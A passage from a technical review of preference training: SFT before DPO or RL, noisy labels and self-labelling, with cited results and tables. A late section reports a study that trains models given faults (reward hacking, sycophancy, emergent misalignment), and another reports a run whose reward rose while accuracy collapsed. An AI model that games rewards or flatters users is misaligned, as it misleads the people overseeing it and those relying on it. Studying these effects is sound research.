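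The two sets of eight examples have the same form, so form can't explain the 8.4-point gap between them. The most likely explanation is that the result of a single run varies by several points, so the gap doesn't show that false sums are better than true ones. The jump from 35% is too large to be explained by this variation, and every version of SFT that Misra and colleagues tried did better than no SFT.

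### One task, two models

Whether SFT helps before RL can also depend on the model. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Their RL method, GSPO, resembles GRPO but updates on whole answers. The reward combined automatic measures of whether a diagram follows the notation's rules (syntax), is easy to read, and matches the description (semantics). The scores below are averages over the valid diagrams among 105 attempts.

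| Model | SFT on the task | Valid diagrams | Syntax | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Yes | 102 | 0.926 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | No | 88 | 0.664 | 0.546 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | Yes | 101 | 0.888 | 0.567 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | No | 94 | 0.875 | 0.601 |

SFT helped Llama on every measure. For Qwen, it made no significant difference to syntax and was associated with lower semantic scores. Rombach and colleagues suggest that Llama's attempts without SFT were all so poor that comparing them gave RL no useful signal, while Qwen could already produce the format and SFT only restricted it to the patterns in the training examples.

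The size of SFT's effect on Llama is doubtful. As a check, Rombach and colleagues ran the same reward through a second, mathematically equivalent implementation. Llama's syntax scores were then 0.869 with SFT and 0.839 without it, so the advantage of SFT fell from 0.26 to 0.03. SFT still increased the number of valid diagrams Llama produced, from 39 to 101. The pattern in semantic scores is more stable. Across six versions of the reward, Llama scored higher with SFT in five, and Qwen scored lower with SFT in five.

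Both models had also been through general instruction training before the study, so "no SFT" here means no SFT on this task. That is a much milder condition than starting from a pretrained model, as the Zephyr ablation did.

### Four explanations for the benefit

SFT can change the output format, the coverage of good answers, the reference model and the ranking all at once. The table shows how well each comparison separates the effect of the ranking from the effects of the other three changes.

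| Comparison | Second stage | What changed besides ranking | Ranking accuracy of the starting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT or none (Tunstall and colleagues) | DPO | Format and reference model | About equal on other datasets |
| SFT or none (Feng and Yang) | DPO, printed without a reference model | The model's internal features | Probably near chance without SFT, about 90% with it |
| Amount of SFT (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | DPO and related methods | Format at the low end, and the reference model where there is one | Not measured |
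| SFT learning rate (Wang, Cheng and colleagues) | DPO and SimPO | Distance from the pretrained model, reference model, training code | Not measured |
| Amount and choice of SFT data (Kang and colleagues) | RL | Coverage | Not measured |
| Eight examples or none (Misra and colleagues) | RL | Format, and through it coverage | Not measured |
| Task SFT or none (Rombach and colleagues) | RL | Format and coverage | Not measured |

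Format explains the most dramatic failures, such as the endless markers in the Zephyr ablation. It also explains the strong effect of eight false sums, and probably the early levelling-off at around a tenth of UltraChat. This fits Gorbatovski and colleagues' point that pairwise losses give no reward for raising or lowering the scores of all answers to a prompt together. A habit that every answer should have, such as stopping at the end, is therefore difficult to learn from pairs. But format doesn't explain everything, because two of Kang's three models were already instruction-tuned and the choice of SFT data still made a large difference to their final results.

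Coverage best explains those differences, but it applies mainly to RL, or to DPO on the model's own samples. The Zephyr ablation used the same comparisons with and without prior SFT, because UltraFeedback contains answers from other models.

A better reference model may contribute to the DPO results, because changing the starting model normally changes the reference too. But it is unlikely to be the main reason, since SimPO and ORPO have no reference model and also benefited from SFT. In addition, when SFT data was scarce (between 1% and 5% of UltraChat), DPO and IPO generally did better than methods without a reference, even though their reference models were then at their weakest.

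Ranking remains as a possible reason that SFT helps, but both DPO comparisons with and without SFT count against it. The two starting points in Tunstall's ablation correspond to Mistral 7B and the released Zephyr SFT model, which had about the same ranking accuracy in the measurements by Chen and colleagues but gave very different results after DPO. In the GPT-2 experiment, two models with very different rankings gave almost the same result. Neither comparison is perfect. Chen and colleagues measured ranking on different answer pairs from those in the DPO stage, and DPO on two labels, as in the GPT-2 experiment, is nearly the same as SFT.

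### A run that would isolate ranking

A proper test needs two starting models that differ in their ranking and in as little else as possible. One could make a second version of an SFT model in which the two answers of each training pair have swapped probabilities. If the SFT model gives the better answer a probability of 0.02 and the worse one 0.01, the swapped version gives them 0.01 and 0.02. The format and the pair's total probability stay the same. The preference pairs should be fixed in advance with external labels, so that coverage can't affect which answers the judges compare.

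In ordinary DPO, the reference model is a copy of the starting model, so reversing one model's ranking also reverses the other's. The loss doesn't require the two models to match, so an experimenter could vary their rankings independently to separate their effects. For the pair above, with $\beta = 1$ and three in four raters preferring the better answer, the DPO formulas predict the following.

| Starting model | Reference model | Weight of the pair at the first step | Odds of the better answer at the optimum |
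|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.5 | 6 to 1 |
| Swapped | Original | 0.8 | 6 to 1 |
| Original | Swapped | 0.2 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Swapped | Swapped | 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 |

In theory, the final odds depend only on the reference model. If the original reference is kept, training should even push a model that starts with the wrong ranking harder toward the right one. If the informal argument is correct, however, the starting model makes the difference, and a swapped start sends training the wrong way. With limited training, the swapped start could finish behind simply because it has further to go, so the experimenter should record the direction of the first updates as well as the final ranking.

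The swap would require some extra training, which could disturb other abilities. A fair control would give the original model the same amount of training on pairs that keep their order. The experiment would need several random seeds because single runs differed so much in the RL studies.

The closest existing experiment is probably Im and Li's training on reversed labels, but their two starting models differed in features as well as ranking.

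## Training runs with noisy or self-produced preference labels

The swapped-start experiment would change the starting model's ranking but keep the labels the same. Most existing experiments instead keep the starting model and make the labels less accurate. Their results indicate how strongly the labels must correlate with the target preference for training to work, and whether the source of the label errors matters.

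If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the labels' tau with the target ordering is $1 - 2e$. This is also their ordinary correlation with the true preferences if the better answer is equally likely to come first or second in a pair. If 45% of the labels are wrong, tau is 0.10, the same as for a model with a ranking accuracy of 55%.

### Random errors in external labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, 2024) estimate that 20 to 40% of labels in common preference data are wrong, a correlation of 0.2 to 0.6. To test how such errors affect DPO, they fine-tuned T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on summaries and dialogue, then sampled eight answers per prompt and grouped them into four pairs. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct, so they could make any share of the labels wrong. They also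 used the reward model to compare the trained model's answers with those of the SFT model.

With up to 30% of labels wrong, each additional 10 points of label error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points of error could lower it by 20 to 30. Training still improved on the SFT model with 45% of labels wrong, but at 50%, where labels carry no information, it made the model worse. For each task, every run began from the same SFT model. If that model's ranking could direct later training, some of the gain should have remained when the labels were uninformative, but none did.

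Later studies found smaller losses at the same error rates. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports DPO win rates over ten random seeds on two datasets. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports win rates against the SFT model in four settings, and the last row gives their range.

| Wrong labels (correlation) | 0% (1.0) | 20% (0.6) | 30% (0.4) | 40% (0.2) |
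|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, ten seeds | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| UltraFeedback, ten seeds | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| Four settings, against SFT | 72.2–85.4% | 64.6–80.4% | Not reported | 54.5–69.8% |

In each of the four settings, the win rate fell more between 20% and 40% than between 0% and 20%. Neither study went above 40%, so the evidence for the steepest part of the curve and the reversal at 50% still comes only from two tasks and one small model.

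*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a stronger opponent, a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means that flipping labels did no harm. Plain DPO scored 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. Label errors can therefore make a model considerably worse even when it remains well ahead of its SFT starting point.

Averaging explains the shape of the curve fairly well. Suppose a share $\eta$ of careful judges prefers one kind of answer to another, and random errors then flip a share $e$ of the labels. The share of labels that favour the better kind becomes

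$$q = (1-e)\,\eta + e\,(1-\eta), \qquad q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(\eta - \tfrac12\right)$$

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that the optimal implicit reward gap is then $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. The gap keeps the correct sign as long as $e$ is below one half. The table uses $\eta = 0.9$ and also gives the chance that most of 100 independent labels favour the better kind, with ties split evenly.

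| Wrong labels | Optimal reward gap | Chance that 100 labels point the right way |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 1.05 | Almost 100% |
| 40% | 0.32 | 95% |
| 45% | 0.16 | 79% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

As the label error rate rises, the reward gap shrinks quickly from the start, but the direction stays reliable until the error rate is close to 50%. Random errors largely cancel out because many comparisons in a dataset involve the same quality, such as whether a summary covers the main point.

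A developer who knows the label error rate $e$ can correct the loss so that its average equals the loss on clean labels. One such method, rDPO, divides by $1-2e$. At 45% error, this multiplies the signal by ten, but it multiplies the random variation at least as much. The evidence on this correction is mixed. In the ten-seed runs, rDPO finished within half a point of DPO at every noise level, but Qu and colleagues found a clear advantage for it with Llama 2 7B.

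Label errors that cluster on close pairs are easier to remove than errors spread at random. Gao and colleagues found that the two kinds did about the same harm when equally common. With clustered errors, keeping only pairs with an estimated confidence above 80% improved results, even though it discarded more than half the data. The same filter did not help with random errors, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The confidence estimates came from the reward model that defined the correct labels, and a developer would not have that model.

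Qu and colleagues instead learn a weight for each pair from the model's implicit rewards. With 20% wrong labels on a summarisation task, correct labels received an average weight of 0.72 and wrong ones 0.33. With 40% wrong labels on a dialogue task, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the method barely distinguished correct labels from wrong ones.

The quantity $1-2e$ also determines the outcome in a theory of reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), it appears as $J$, the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. As long as the starting model gives both kinds of answer some probability, accuracy rises to 100% if $J$ is positive and falls to zero if $J$ is negative. The starting accuracy affects only how long this takes. But the theory holds $J$ fixed during training, which is unrealistic when the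 model supplies its own labels.

### Errors that a model repeats

When a model labels its own preference pairs, its errors are systematic. If it overrates confident-sounding answers, it will mislabel many pairs in the same way, and more data will not cancel the mistake. In the earlier linear example, random errors only shortened the update, while labels from the model's own scores made the update point along the model's current weights.

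Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error in online DPO without correct answers. The model samples several solutions to each problem, and those that reach the most common final answer become the chosen ones. For problems with two possible answers, let $B$ be 1 if the model's more likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the chance that a vote among the samples fails to pick that more likely answer. The chance of a wrong label is

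$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V$$

More votes shrink $V$ exponentially but leave $B$ unchanged. If a model answers correctly 60% of the time, a majority of 31 votes is wrong about 13% of the time and a majority of 101 votes about 2%. If it answers correctly 40% of the time, those error rates are about 87% and 98%, so extra votes make the labels worse. The vote counts look alike in both cases, so external labels are needed to distinguish them.

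*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a run in which this kind of error took over. Qwen3 1.7B Base was trained by reinforcement learning on its own majority answers to maths problems. It ended up answering "1" to almost every problem, although "1" was correct only about 2.4% of the time. The average training reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was steadily improving.

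*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) investigates the cause of such collapses by comparing training on true labels, on majority labels, and on majority labels with the wrong ones removed. Training on all majority labels improved the model at first and then rapidly damaged it, and the labels became less accurate before the collapse. Removing the wrong labels kept training stable, so the wrong labels were responsible, but removing them requires knowing the correct answers.

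Refreshing the labels during training also contributes to instability. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers collected once from the starting model. Training was much more stable than with labels from the changing model, and performance was comparable. The fixed labels still contained the starting model's errors, but the number of errors could not grow as training continued.

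A habit such as answering "1" can spread because the model can use it on every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that the same algorithm can be safe with few training problems and collapse with many. Every problem pushes at once on a parameter that moves all answers the same way, while a parameter that matters for a single problem is pushed only by that problem. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. Models that began confident never collapsed, though their answers were not necessarily right.

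The dependence on the number of problems may also explain a surprising result in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. In one run, the researchers chose 32 training problems on which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of its majority answers to those problems was correct, but its performance on two other maths tests had improved.

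### Majority answers in place of correct ones

Self-labelling can work very well for a few rounds. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on maths problems without using the correct answers as labels. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem. They took a solution with the most common final answer as the chosen one and a solution with the least common answer as the rejected one. At first they kept only problems where the most common answer got at least half the votes, and they raised this threshold in the next round. The loss combined DPO with an SFT term on the chosen solution, and weighted each pair by the difference in votes.

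The table compares this method with training on correct answers and on the scores of an external reward model. The MATH problems come from competitions and are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Source of labels | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | MATH, round 1 | MATH, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 61.0% | 63.9% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| Correct answer | 61.4% | 64.3% | 18.6% | 20.3% |
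| External reward model | 48.7% | 50.1% | 18.1% | 18.1% |

The untrained model scored 41.2% on GSM8K and 14.5% on MATH. After two rounds, training on majority labels worked almost as well as training on correct answers, and a third round added less than half a point. The external reward model did worse than majority labels and put more pairs in the wrong order, so an external signal is not necessarily more accurate than a self-produced one.

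The majority labels were far better than chance. Somers' D, a rank correlation similar to tau, was 0.80 between vote share and correctness on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH. Prasad and colleagues also varied the share of votes that the top answer needed, and for each threshold they report how much more often the chosen solution was correct than the rejected one. This difference equals tau if a pair counts as 1 when only the chosen solution is correct, −1 when only the rejected one is, and 0 otherwise.

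| Votes required | Tau of the labels | Training pairs | MATH accuracy after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 0.44 | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 0.57 | 1,800 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 0.68 | 700 | 14.8% |

Accuracy rose with the threshold tau until too few pairs were left. Even a tau of 0.18 gave a small gain, although the threshold also changed which problems were in the training data.

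The method did use some external information, because Prasad and colleagues chose the vote threshold and the best version of each model by accuracy on held-out problems with known answers. This would help catch a collapse early. Training also started from a pretrained model without instruction tuning, so part of the jump on GSM8K may come from learning to present an answer properly.

### Labels from a weaker model

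Another way to use fewer human labels is to train a small model to imitate them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* trains annotator models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels, then uses them to label the rest of the data for training models of up to 14 billion parameters. The signal is external because the annotator is separate from the model being trained. The annotators agreed with human labels on 63 to 69% of pairs from HH-RLHF and its subsets, a correlation of 0.26 to 0.38.

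The method weights each pair by the annotator's confidence. If the annotator gives its label a probability $p$ of being right, the weight is $2p-1$, which rises from 0 for a coin-flip label ($p = 1/2$) to 1 for a certain one ($p = 1$). For a well-calibrated annotator, $p = 1-e$, where $e$ is the probability that the label is wrong, so the weight equals the label's expected correlation with the true preference, $1-2e$.

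The measure of success was how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the SFT model's. The results below are averages over three datasets, with DPO as the base method.

| Model in training | Human labels | Weak labels, unweighted | Weak labels, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

The last two columns differ in label accuracy as well as weighting, because the unweighted labels came from annotators trained by another method, which agreed with human labels only 52 to 57% of the time. The SFT model also differed between label sources because it was trained on the answers each source had chosen, and a weaker SFT model would be easier to beat. Each figure comes from a single run.

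A better test of weighting kept the same annotator but changed the weight from $2p-1$ to $p$, which still gives a label with $p = 0.5$ half the maximum weight. The average over HH-RLHF and its two subsets fell from 72.7% to 69.4%. This supports concentrating on reliable labels, but it doesn't show that weak annotators are better than people.

### More accuracy, less variety

Average accuracy can rise while other abilities decline, even with correct labels. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on common sense, maths and coding. After one round of SFT, each model repeatedly sampled 50 answers per question and trained on them. The models produced the answers themselves, but the correctness labels came from known solutions. Some runs used SFT on correct answers, some used DPO on correct and incorrect ones, and some alternated between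 the two methods.

First-try accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds. Mistral 7B, for example, went from 61.8% to 71.0% on GSM8K with repeated DPO. But its answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. The first SFT model could solve nearly all the newly solved problems within 64 attempts, so training had mostly made it better at producing solutions it could already find.

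Wu and colleagues then tested the GSM8K-trained models on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Repeated DPO raised overall accuracy but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels.

The starting model's accuracy did help predict which method would work best. When more than half of its sampled answers were correct, DPO or the alternating method gave the best final accuracy in all eight cases. When fewer were correct, SFT alone was best in three of four cases. Wu and colleagues call the share of correct samples "correct answer coverage", but it is an average accuracy, so it could be high even if some problems have no correct samples. The rule is plausible, but they derived it from these same 12 cases.

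### A start that points the wrong way

If training can build on a model's good initial tendencies, it might also entrench bad ones. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this by deliberately giving seven models a fault and then training them to be consistent with themselves. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and GPT-OSS families.

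In five of the seven methods, the model generated its own training answers. Depending on the method, it picked its most confident answer, chose among answers from different decoding procedures using a separate ranking model, kept answers that agreed across formats, revised its drafts, or scored its own work. The other two methods trained the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue, by matching either its answers or its internal activations. All seven used fine-tuning, not DPO.

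| Fault given to the model | Runs in which the fault shrank |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment: broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training on unsafe advice | 72% of 160 |
| Reward hacking: exploiting the test instead of doing the task | 63% of 175 |
| Spurious correlation: relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | 50% of 173 |
| Sycophancy: confirming a user's wrong answer | 25% of 174 |

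Sycophancy grew in most runs, but reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually shrank, so training does not always reinforce an initial fault. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to sycophantic answers following one stable pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking takes many forms. They found that the training answers produced by an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Searching for agreement preserves a fault that always takes the same form but tends to remove one that varies.

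The starting point still mattered for sycophancy. Self-training raised it by 19.8 percentage points on average in the Llama base models but left it almost unchanged (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned versions. The activation-matching method raised sycophancy by 18.8 points on average. In earlier work, the same method had reinforced good behaviour. Africa and Mani attribute this to the starting models, which usually gave non-sycophantic answers when the prompt contained no misleading cue. Their own models were already sycophantic on such prompts, so the method trained them to copy that sycophancy.

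In one control, models trained on a single answer of their own to each prompt, generated by always taking the most likely next token. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, so training on their own output was not enough to increase it. In a second control, an external reward model selected among the model's answers, and sycophancy also grew. Such a reward model gives little protection if it also favours sycophantic answers or has only sycophantic answers to choose from.

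The faults were artificial, and the largest models had only one run per condition. Harmful compliance on a separate benchmark began near zero and rose in 489 of 494 runs, to an average score of 0.11, so a good start on one measure did not guarantee safety.

### Checking tau by subgroup

A developer can check for these problems with a small sample of external labels. The overall tau is not enough, because errors often cluster. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of majority answers that are wrong rises sharply with difficulty. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies code graders that accept some incorrect programs. Their errors looked harmless on average, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on predictable tasks.

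Before training, set aside prompts and divide them into groups chosen in advance, such as easy and hard problems, or prompts with and without a user's opinion. Take one pair of the model's answers per prompt and have people or a reliable test label it without seeing the model's choice. If the training labels agree with the external ones on a share $A$ of $n$ pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for tau is

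$$(2A - 1) \;\pm\; 1.96 \times 2\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

Near $A = 0.5$, the margin is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.2 for 100 pairs and 0.1 for 400. Very small groups should therefore be given more pairs or merged with others. In the invented example below, the total looks fine but one group does not.

| Group | Pairs | Correct labels | Tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 300 | 68% | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.47 |
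| Hard problems | 100 | 36% | −0.28 | −0.47 to −0.09 |
| All | 400 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Self-labelled training would probably help on the easy problems and reinforce mistakes on the hard ones.

The external labels may contain errors too. If those errors are independent of the model's, the measured tau is the true tau multiplied by the external labels' own correlation with the truth. External labels that are 80% accurate would reduce a true tau of 0.50 to a measured 0.30. This reduction makes a problem harder to detect but does not reverse the sign of tau.

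Repeating the check on the same pairs after each round shows whether the model's labels have improved. If 30 of 400 pairs change from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, tau has risen by 2 × (30 − 14)/400 = 0.08, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.14. This interval is about half as wide as it would be with two separate samples of 400. Labelling some fresh answers from the current model also helps, because a habit such as answering "1" may not appear in the original pairs.

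With ten groups and no real effects, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is about 40%, so the developer should check a surprising result in one group with a second sample. If the interval is still below zero, the developer should use external labels for that group or leave it out of the next round.
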